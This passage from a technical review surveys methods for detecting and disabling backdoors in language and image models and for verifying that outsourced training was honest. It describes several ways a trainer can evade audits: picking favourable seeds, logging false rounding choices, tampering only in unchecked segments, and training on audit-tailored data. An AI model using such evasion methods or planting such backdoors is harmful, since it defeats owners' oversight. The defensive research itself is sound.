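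Detectors worked fairly well when the network design or data source changed. They were very sensitive to the learning rate, the length of training and the model's accuracy, all of which an outside trainer could vary for innocent reasons. A detection rate from one trial is therefore weak evidence of how well the same tool would work on a model from an unfamiliar trainer. Combining detectors from different teams worked better than combining those from one team.

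### Comparing a language model with a trusted one

Many owners of language models pay someone to fine-tune a public model rather than train one from scratch. They can then compare the fine-tuned model with the original. The simplest way is to run the same text through both models and subtract one set of activations from the other. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) found that when a model has been fine-tuned on a narrow subject, the differences on the first few words of random text are enough to reveal the subject.

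*Watch the Weights* (2025) compares a model's weights before and after fine-tuning to find the main directions in which they changed. It then monitors the model in use for inputs that produce unusual activity along those directions. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) compare each unit of a fine-tuned model with the same unit in the original. This comparison helped an auditor find hidden behaviours.

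These methods need the exact model from before the fine-tuning. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (Haselhorst, Flek and Mai, 2026) describes a method that doesn't. The researchers take a public model they assume to be clean, possibly from a different family, and train it to copy the suspect model's activations on about 10,000 ordinary prompts. These prompts almost certainly don't include the trigger, so the copy learns how the suspect model handles ordinary text but not the hidden behaviour. The researchers then run other prompts through both models and look for the ones on which the activations differ most.

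The researchers tried this with 518 groups of ten prompts on topics an ordinary user might raise. One suspect model quotes the villain Voldemort when a user is obsessive about Harry Potter. On prompts with the real trigger, the difference was 204 standard deviations above the average for ordinary prompts. On near misses, which an owner is much more likely to have, it was only 3.7. That still pushed related groups towards the top of the list, which could give the owner a clue. The researchers had asked for a few groups close to the triggers, reasoning that any large collection would contain some. A smaller or narrower collection could therefore do worse.

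In *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs*, Mahmoud, Kassem and colleagues (2026) investigated whether different backdoors use the same internal mechanisms. They used a sparse autoencoder, a program that rewrites activations as a long list of features, only a few of which are active at a time. They ran triggered prompts through a clean model and its backdoored versions and recorded which features changed most. Five features ranked among the ten most changed for at least two of the three backdoors.

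A small classifier based on such features, trained on one backdoor, could also recognise prompts that trigger other backdoors. It checks individual prompts, so it can raise an alarm only when a prompt contains a trigger. That could protect a model in use, but the owner couldn't use it to check before deployment whether the model was safe.

### Detectors without a reference

Someone who downloads a model of unknown origin may have nothing to compare it with. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) argues that a practical detector also can't assume anything about the trigger or the hidden behaviour. Haselhorst and colleagues describe a scanner that meets this standard by getting a model to repeat poisoned examples it memorised in training, then searching them for working triggers. When they tried it on their own backdoor, they found only weak signs of memorisation.

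*Lazare, veni foras* (Zeng, Severi and colleagues, November 2026) studies backdoors that attackers insert by editing weights directly, and it reports both rates an owner needs. AI agents built the detectors, which worked without a reference model. The table lists the results alongside those of the other language-model tools.

| Tool | What it flags | Trusted model needed | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
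| *Watch the Weights* | Triggered inputs in use | Yes, the original | 56% to 100% caught on first appearance, about 1% false alarms |
| Haselhorst and colleagues | Prompts related to a hidden behaviour | Yes, but from any family | 0.30 to 0.74 on a top-ten ranking score for eight backdoors, against about 0.02 for random order |
| Mahmoud and colleagues | Triggered prompts | Yes, to find the features | Works on backdoors not used to train it |
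| BAIT | Tampered models | No | AUC of 0.98 |
| Zeng and colleagues | Models with edited weights | No | 91.4% caught, 9.7% false alarms |

The ranking score used by Haselhorst and colleagues is not a detection rate, because every model, clean or sabotaged, has ten prompts at the top of its list, and someone has to judge whether they look suspicious.

A false-alarm rate of 9.7% is a serious problem when tampering is rare. If one downloaded model in 1,000 has a backdoor, a scan of 10,000 models would flag about nine of the ten bad ones and 969 clean ones. Fewer than 1% of the flagged models would have a backdoor. The scan could still be useful as a low-effort way to choose which models to examine more closely.

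Examining a model's weights and activations may not settle whether it was sabotaged, however. *Detecting Whether an LLM has been Backdoored*, a 2026 benchmark, tested a range of techniques on several kinds of backdoor, including one designed to escape detection. Some techniques could flag poisoned models, but none reliably revealed what the backdoor was. Any fine-tuning changes a model's weights and activations, so a fair test also needs clean models that went through harmless fine-tuning, which *Can we find whether models have been backdoored* uses as controls. And the proofs by Goldwasser and colleagues mean that some backdoors can't be detected by any efficient tool.

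### Switching a backdoor off

An owner who can't find a backdoor might still try to disable it. In its last year, TrojAI held rounds in which teams tried to repair models, and scored them by

(share of the backdoor's success removed) × (share of the model's ability kept)

A perfect repair scores 1. In the round for language models, the best entry scored 0.52, and an example program from the organisers came third with 0.45.

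A gentler approach is steering, which adds a chosen direction to a model's activations, or subtracts it, while the model runs. Mahmoud and colleagues suppressed their shared features one at a time in backdoored models that they had not used to find those features. Suppressing the best single feature cut the backdoor's success by 100% in a model that refuses harmless requests, by 96% in one that misjudges the tone of a text and by 81% in one that gives harmful advice to users from a certain country. For a tone backdoor inserted by editing weights, the largest reduction was only 42%.

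In *Ghost Hunt* (November 2026), Harabor, Ye and colleagues tried to switch off the backdoors in 16 models with up to 8 billion parameters by steering them. They built a direction from six generic questions that Anthropic had used to recognise when a sleeper agent was about to misbehave. Steering along it worked no better than steering in random directions. A direction built from the real trigger worked better, but an owner wouldn't know the trigger. No single adjustment switched off the backdoor across a whole family of models without breaking them, and multiple-choice tests could miss the damage to the models' written answers.

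Harabor and colleagues did not test whether generic questions help with detection, so this result doesn't rule it out. A signal can be useful for detecting a behaviour without controlling it. Mahmoud and colleagues saw something similar with a direction that separates good from bad behaviour in general. Adding it to clean prompts produced bad behaviour up to 100% of the time, but subtracting it from triggered prompts reduced four of six backdoors by 15% or less.

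### Would these tools notice a weakened class?

No published trial seems to have scored a detector on a model whose only fault was a weakened class, such as the networks that Yuan and colleagues damaged through dropout. TrojAI nearly ruled such models out. Its detectors kept mistaking ordinary misclassification for backdoors, so the organisers made their models as accurate as they could and excluded those that weren't accurate enough. The teams added filters to suppress the remaining false alarms, since a detector that flagged a model for a weak class would have lost points.

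How each method works gives some idea of what it would find. Trigger reconstruction looks for a small patch that makes the model assign every image to one class. In a model biased towards "apple", every image already has a slightly higher apple score, so the patch could be a little smaller than usual. But a photograph of a bus, whose apple score is near zero, would still need a large change, so the program would probably find nothing abnormal. If a model never predicted "apple", the patch for that class might be unusually large, but the program looks for unusually small ones.

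Activation matching would probably fail for the more basic reason that it finds behaviour ordinary data doesn't trigger, whereas a weakened class shows up on ordinary data. A copy trained to match the suspect model's activations on photographs that include apples would learn to mishandle apples too, so their outputs would match. Haselhorst and colleagues report success with a model that answers multiple-choice questions almost at random unless the prompt contains a password. That model is also deliberately weakened, but its weakness depends on whether the password is present.

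The test of final-layer weights looks more promising. In the tilted models, a few units learned almost only from examples of the target class, so the weights from those units to that class may be unusually large. Researchers could check this with little compute by training a few hundred small networks, some with the dropout attack and some without. The networks trained without the attack would have to include some that perform poorly on particular classes, or the test might only detect poor performance.

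Even a successful detector would add little where the owner has enough labelled examples to test the model on the class directly. Internal methods would be more useful for groups that nobody has thought to label, but they haven't been tested there either.

### Finding a defect and finding its cause

Suppose Ana finds that her filter misses violent drawings. The training data may have contained few drawings, someone may have mislabelled them by accident, or a bug may have dropped them from some batches. An attacker may also have done any of these things on purpose. All four could leave much the same weights, because intentions affect training only through the data and the calculations.

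A mechanism that looks like a backdoor can arise without sabotage. Reese and colleagues found "natural trojans" in clean models that had learned misleading shortcuts, such as linking cows with grassy backgrounds. An attacker can exploit these shortcuts much like planted triggers. Shone and Dunlap examined models that developers had trained to forget dangerous cybersecurity knowledge. Some of the training methods seemed to hide the knowledge behind something like a backdoor instead of removing it. A detector that flagged such a model would correctly identify the mechanism, even though the developers had been trying to make the model safer.

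How far a defect points to sabotage depends on how often honest training produces the same thing:

odds of sabotage afterwards = odds beforehand × (chance of the defect in a sabotaged run / chance of the defect in an honest run)

Suppose, using invented numbers, that one run in 1,000 is sabotaged, that sabotage always produces a class this weak, and that one honest run in 100 does too. Finding such a class then raises the probability of sabotage from 0.1% to only about 9%. A hidden instruction that makes an AI agent download a program from an unknown address is much stronger evidence, because honest training would almost never produce it. Even then, the outside trainer may not be to blame, since a stranger could have poisoned the data the owner supplied.

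What the owner should do after rejecting the model depends on what caused the weakness. If the data are at fault, another trainer using the same data will deliver the same weakness. If the software has a bug, the same trainer can fix it and try again, but if someone at the trainer is responsible, a second run there may be no safer. The finished model seldom contains enough information to tell these cases apart, so the owner needs records of the data, code and random choices used to train it.

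## Checking the training process instead of the finished model

An owner who wants to know whether the trainer followed instructions has to check the training itself. Researchers have built several prototypes for this. Most repeat parts of the run and compare the results, while others use cryptographic proofs or protected hardware. Other researchers have found ways to fool some of these prototypes.

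### Why logs are not enough

Ana logged the numbers that entered and left each core operation. With these she can check a matrix multiplication, because repeating it should give the same answer. But dropout is random, so it has no single right answer to check against. Lee, Jin and colleagues (2025) point out in *Verifiable Dropout* that this lets a trainer pass off a deliberate choice as bad luck, which they call "plausible deniability".

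With 100 units and a dropout rate of 0.5, all 2¹⁰⁰ selections of units to drop are equally likely, so finding the most harmful one in a log does not prove sabotage.

The owner can solve this by taking the choice away from the trainer. Once both sides have agreed on a random number generator and a seed, only one selection is correct at each step, and any other selection indicates sabotage or a bug.

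The trainer shouldn't choose the random seed. Honest runs with different seeds can produce models that perform very differently on a single class, so a dishonest trainer could train many times, deliver the model with the most useful weakness, and still pass an inspection of every step of that run.

Even with an agreed seed, a trainer can record the correct selections in the log and train on different ones, so someone has to repeat the training calculation to check the log.

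### Repeating the run

A basic replay works like this:

1. The owner gives the trainer the data, the network's layout, the training settings and the seed.
2. The trainer runs the training and saves a checkpoint at regular intervals. Each checkpoint contains the weights and anything else that later steps depend on, such as running averages of past gradients.
3. The trainer sends the owner a hash of every checkpoint. A hash is a short code calculated from a file, and finding a second file with the same hash is infeasible, so the trainer can't swap checkpoints later.
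4. An auditor picks some segments at random. For each one, the auditor loads the checkpoint at the start, repeats the training steps and compares the result with the next checkpoint.
5. The owner checks that the delivered model matches the last hash.

The trainer must send the hashes before the auditor picks the segments. Otherwise a dishonest trainer could follow the rules only in the segments that will be checked.

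Srivastava, Arora and Boneh (2024), in *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism*, describe a version for disputes, in which the auditor repeats the whole run. Both sides arrange their hashes in a tree, where each hash above the bottom row is calculated from the two below it. If the top hashes match, so do all the checkpoints. If they don't, the two sides work down the tree to the first checkpoint where they differ, which takes ten rounds for 1,024 checkpoints. A judge with little computing power can then repeat only the segment of training that ends at that checkpoint to see who is right. This also protects an honest trainer from a false accusation.

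The auditor needs a clean copy of the software. If the trainer and the auditor both install the same corrupted dropout package, the replay will reproduce the sabotage and the checkpoints will match.

### How many segments to repeat

Repeating a whole run takes about as much computing power as the original training, which is what the owner outsourced to avoid. Random spot checks are cheaper. Suppose a run has N segments, the trainer tampered with k of them, and the auditor replays m. The chance of picking at least one bad segment is

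1 − C(N − k, m) / C(N, m)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. The fraction is the chance that all m segments come from the N − k honest ones. The table shows the result for a run of 1,000 segments.

| Segments tampered with | 10 replayed | 100 replayed | 300 replayed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 10% | 30% |
| 10 | 10% | 65% | 97% |
| 100 | 65% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

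The dropout attack that biased a model towards "apple" kept the same units off for almost the whole run, so replaying a single segment would probably expose it. Brief interference is harder to catch. In one of Shumailov and colleagues' experiments, manipulating a single epoch left accuracy lower even 90 epochs later. If a run has 100 epochs and the auditor replays ten full epochs chosen at random, the chance of including the manipulated one is 10%.

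Shorter segments make better use of the same computing power. If the auditor divides those 100 epochs into 1,000 segments and replays 100 of them, the chance rises to 65%. The drawback is storage, since a thousand checkpoints of a network with 23 million weights take up about 92 gigabytes, not counting the other data each checkpoint needs.

Undeclared training data tend to affect many steps. Souly and colleagues found that about 250 poisoned documents could plant a backdoor in a language model. If a trainer slipped one into each of 250 steps in a 100,000-step run, replaying a randomly chosen 1% of the steps would have a 92% chance of including at least one poisoned step.

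A penalty can make up for a low chance of detection. *OVIG* (Su, Yao and colleagues, 2026) requires the trainer to put down a deposit and forfeit it if a replay fails. With a 10% chance of detection, the deposit has to be about ten times what the trainer would gain by cheating. This should deter a provider who wants to save money on computing, but a rival or an angry employee may not care about the deposit.

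### When honest machines disagree

The calculation above assumes that an honest replay matches the trainer's result exactly. On different hardware it usually doesn't, because machines add numbers in different orders and round them differently. In an example from *Hawkeye* (Badash, Boneh and colleagues, 2026), multiplying (65504, 1, −65504, 1) by (1, 0.001, 1, 0.001) and adding the four products should give 0.002. Nvidia's A100 graphics processor gives 0.0020, and its L40S gives 0.

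Over a whole run, such differences produce different models. Srivastava and colleagues trained ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10 with three types of graphics processor, using the same software, the same seed and the settings meant to make results repeatable. The models' accuracies were 89.9%, 90.2% and 90.7%.

One solution is for the trainer and the auditor to calculate with more digits than they need, using 64-bit numbers, and round to 32 bits after each layer. Their machines mostly disagree in the last digits, which rounding removes. But rounding can also enlarge a difference when a number lies almost halfway between two rounded values. If one machine gets 2.4999 and the other 2.5001, rounding to whole numbers gives 2 and 3. The trainer therefore logs which way it rounded any number too close to halfway, and the auditor copies that direction where the two machines would otherwise round differently.

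With this method, every pairing of the three processor types produced identical weights. The table shows the overhead for the two models in the study, with times relative to training without rounding or logging.

| | ResNet-50, trained from scratch | GPT-2, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|
| Number of weights | 23 million | 117 million |
| Trainer's time | 1.2 times | 1.4 times |
| Auditor's time | 1.3 times | 1.7 times |
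| Compressed log for one step | 91 to 96 MB | 18 to 20 MB |

At 91 megabytes a step, the logs for the full 100-epoch ResNet-50 run would take up about 7 terabytes. The auditor needed only 20 to 25 of the logged choices in each step, but nobody knows in advance which ones.

A dishonest trainer could also log false rounding directions, which the auditor would copy. Srivastava and colleagues argue that this gives the trainer little power, because every model the trainer could produce still comes from the agreed data and settings. On their measure of distance between weights, models trained on different processors were 1.1 apart, while models given their data in a different order were 133 apart. The researchers leave a full analysis of this attack to later work.

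Forcing a machine to do its sums in a fixed order can also make results repeatable, but training takes longer. In the slowest case Zhuang and colleagues measured, it took 746% of the normal computing time, or about seven and a half times as long. That case was a small network with unusually large filters on an old processor. Ten common image networks took between 1.01 and 2.11 times as long. Fixing the order also guarantees the same result only on the same type of hardware.

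In *OPEN-1B*, Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues (2026) went further and trained a language model with 1.61 billion weights so that anyone can repeat any step, bit for bit, on a single ordinary computer. Their software fixes the order of every sum, including sums across the 48 processors in the cluster. It calculates each random number directly from the seed and the number's position in the series, so the result doesn't depend on how many processors share the work. Training was about five times slower than with optimised standard software, so the researchers could use only about a tenth as much text as a comparable open model was trained on, and their model does worse on benchmarks.

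The auditor could instead imitate the trainer's hardware. Badash and colleagues worked out how three generations of Nvidia processors add and round, then reproduced large matrix multiplications exactly on an ordinary processor. The trainer doesn't have to change anything or slow down, and the auditor only needs to know which processor the trainer used. Matrix multiplication is most but not all of the computation in training, so a replay system would also need other parts.

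### Accepting small differences

An auditor can also tolerate small mismatches. The best-known early scheme, *Proof-of-Learning* (2021), was partly a way for developers to show that a stolen model was theirs. The trainer keeps a log of checkpoints and the data used between them, and the auditor accepts a segment if

distance(saved checkpoint, replayed checkpoint) ≤ ε

where ε is large enough to allow for rounding differences. Critics soon attacked the tolerance. *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning* (2021) pointed out that a distance reduces millions of weights to one number, so several different checkpoints can fall within the limit. *Can Membership Inferencing be Refuted?* (2023) describes how someone can replace examples in the log with others that produce almost the same updates. A valid log may therefore not show which data the trainer used. *Proof-of-Learning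 is Currently More Broken Than You Think* (2022) questioned whether faking a log really takes as much computing as training the model.

Su and colleagues set their tolerance more carefully. They run the agreed training on several types of processor, measure how much the gradients differ, and set the limit from the whole spread of differences instead of a single distance. Tampering that affects only a few weights can be undetectable from a single distance but still visible in the spread. Their system caught every case of four common kinds of cheating, such as skipping data or calculating with fewer digits. It also withstood an attacker who knew the limit and tried to change particular predictions while staying within it. Proof-of-learning failed against that attacker in at least one setting, even with a checkpoint for every step.

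None of these tests altered dropout, but choosing the wrong units to drop normally changes the gradients, so a replay with the correct selection should detect it. The system covers only tampering that shows up in the gradients, and it excludes attacks on the running averages that some training methods keep. It increased computation by 14.3%, not counting the work of setting the limit.

Any tolerance also produces false alarms. With fixed training settings, Su and colleagues rejected fewer than 0.5% of honest segments. At a rate of 0.5%, an auditor who replays 20 segments of an honest run would reject at least one about 10% of the time, so the owner should ask for a second replay before accusing anyone.

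*Training Witnesses* proposes doing more of the work on the trainer's side. Software there records a fingerprint of the weights before and after every step, so each step has to start where the last one ended. It also replays a random 1% of the steps. Training a model with 2 billion weights this way took at most 1.19 times as long as ordinary training. The checks caught undeclared data almost every time when it was added in amounts that earlier studies had found sufficient for poisoning. The fast version assumes that the trainer can't alter a scrambled program running on the trainer's own machine.

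### Proving that dropout was honest

An auditor who replays a segment has to see the data and the weights, which the trainer or owner may want to keep secret. Lee and colleagues designed Verifiable Dropout for such cases. It combines a digital signature with a zero-knowledge proof, which can show that a calculation is correct without revealing the numbers that went into it.

For each dropout step, the trainer's software combines the model's name, the step, the batch, the layer and a fresh number from the auditor. The trainer signs a hash of the combination with a secret key, and a hash of the signature becomes the seed. The auditor can check the signature with the matching public key and recalculate the seed.

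The software then expands the seed into a series of whole numbers u between 0 and 2³², one for each output of the layer. With a dropout rate p, it keeps an output if

u ≥ p × 2³²

and sets it to zero otherwise. This list of what to keep and what to drop is called a mask. Finally, the trainer generates a proof that a fixed program calculated the mask from this seed and applied it at the agreed rate. The auditor receives the proof and hashes of the mask and the result, but not the data.

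Lee and colleagues tampered with a valid record in three ways: replacing the seed, claiming a different dropout rate and changing the layer's numbers. The system caught all three every time. These tests show that the parts of the record fit together. The researchers did not train a model under the dropout attack to see whether the system would stop it.

The signature step might also give a dishonest trainer some choice of seed. The prototype uses Ed25519, a signature scheme in which the holder of the secret key can produce more than one valid signature for the same message. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that their construction isn't a standard "verifiable random function", which would allow only one valid result.

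The proofs are slow. Proving one dropout step took roughly 6 to 40 seconds for arrays of 128 to 2,048 numbers. A layer with 4,096 units and a batch of 128 examples needs an array of about 524,000 numbers. If the time keeps growing at the same rate, proving one step of that layer would take two to three hours, and a training run has thousands of steps. Lee and colleagues suggest proving only a random sample of layers and steps. The spot-check formula would then also apply.

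The proof also covers only the dropout calculation, so it doesn't show that the inputs came from honest training or that the network used the outputs. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) describes systems that prove every update of a training run and combine the proofs into one certificate. These systems require even more computation. Srivastava and colleagues cite a 2024 system that needed 22 minutes for a single batch of 16 images on a network with about 10 million weights, while their own replay method took 6 seconds.

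Some newer proofs take less computation because they prove less. In *zkLLMPoT* (2026), the trainer proves that a language model with the declared design reaches a stated score on a given set of texts. The proof guarantees that the trainer calculated the score correctly, but the test can miss the same failures as any other held-out test.

### Protecting the random numbers

An honest trainer may also want protection, since a corrupted package or a weak seed can spoil a run without the trainer knowing. Prabhu and colleagues propose a tool for this called RNGGuard, which first scans a library's code for every function that depends on random numbers. During training, it replaces insecure functions with its own versions, which take their seed from the operating system. In a second mode, it also tests the numbers in samples of 100 and warns if they don't fit the expected pattern.

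Training a small image network on CIFAR-10 for one epoch normally took the researchers 15 seconds. Replacing the functions raised this to 22 seconds, or 47% longer, and testing the numbers raised it to 132 seconds. In a separate experiment with a training method that protects private data, testing only every tenth series and letting training continue during the tests reduced the time to about twice normal.

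RNGGuard detected an altered function that set a network's starting weights from the wrong distribution, and restored the right one. But the tests give a warning whenever a result would occur by chance less than 1% of the time, so a good random number generator would set off about 100 warnings in 10,000 tests. Passing the tests is also weak evidence that a generator is secure, because insecure generators can pass them too, as Prabhu and colleagues note.

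The main limitation for Ana is that RNGGuard runs on the trainer's machine, so a dishonest trainer can switch it off. Fresh seeds from the operating system also make a replay impossible unless the software records them.

### Secure hardware

Training can also run inside a secure enclave, a protected area of the processor. The processor uses a key built into the chip to sign a statement that identifies the program. If Ana approved a training program in advance, she could check that the provider ran that program and not one with a different dropout layer. Nvidia's H100, a processor widely used for AI, offers this protection with some loss of speed.

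The owner then has to trust the manufacturer and the chip. Srivastava and colleagues warn that clients lose all security guarantees if an attacker extracts the signing key from even one processor. Su and colleagues cite recent work showing that AI programs in protected areas can still be at risk from the machine around them. The thread-timing attack by Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues is an example. The signed statement also only identifies the program, so if the approved program already contains a corrupted package, the hardware will protect the corrupted version.

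*VeriTrain* (2023) runs a program in secure hardware on the provider's machine to check statistically for unusual changes in the model's weights during training. Such changes can reveal that the provider invented updates instead of calculating them. The paper reports that the program detects invented updates well, with moderate overhead, but it assumes a "lazy" provider who wants to do as little work as possible. A saboteur may do all the work and change only a few random choices, so the updates could look much more like those of an honest run.

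### Certificates that hold only for the audit

A valid proof can still mislead the owner about how the model will behave. In some systems, a developer proves that a model meets a standard, such as a minimum accuracy, on an auditor's data while keeping the model secret. *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues, July 2026) showed that a developer who knows those data in advance can get a certificate for a model that performs badly elsewhere. In one experiment, a model scored over 99% on the audit data and under 30% on fresh data of the same kind.

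The researchers left the cryptography and the training procedure intact. The developer trained the model correctly, on data chosen to produce a model that would pass the audit, so a proof that the training followed the rules would also have been valid. Standard statistical comparisons of the training and audit data did not reveal the problem.

Luck and colleagues found six of nine published systems at least partly vulnerable. Three of the six are less certain because their descriptions leave out some details, though they suggest that the auditor would use public data. The remedy is to test the model on data that are independent of both the model and its training data. In practice, the developer has to commit to the finished model before seeing the audit data, and the auditor needs fresh data each time. Ana's private test set meets this condition as long as she hasn't used it to give the trainer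 feedback.

### Faithful training on bad data

Suppose Ana's provider passes every check in this section. The seed was hers, the replayed segments match and the hash of the delivered model is correct. The filter would still let violent drawings through if someone had mislabelled them as "benign" before she sent the data. The backdoored spam filters that Roychoudhury and Veldanda trained would also pass a replay, because the sabotage was in the emails and the training was normal.

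Donaghy and colleagues also say that being able to repeat every step of training doesn't remove their model's biases. It does let an auditor know exactly which data went into the model, and so rule out a backdoor that depends on undisclosed data. A backdoor in the disclosed data could still be missed, because a few hundred poisoned documents are hard to spot among hundreds of billions of words.

A replay will also reproduce an honest accident. One of the small networks that Pham and colleagues trained almost completely lost the ability to recognise one digit, apparently because of unlucky starting weights. An auditor using the same seed and matching arithmetic would get the same bad network and confirm that the trainer had done nothing wrong.

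That confirmation is still useful to an owner who has found a weak class. If a full replay on independent software matches, Ana can stop suspecting the provider's dropout layer and look at her own data, settings and seed. If it doesn't match, she can start looking at the first segment that differs.
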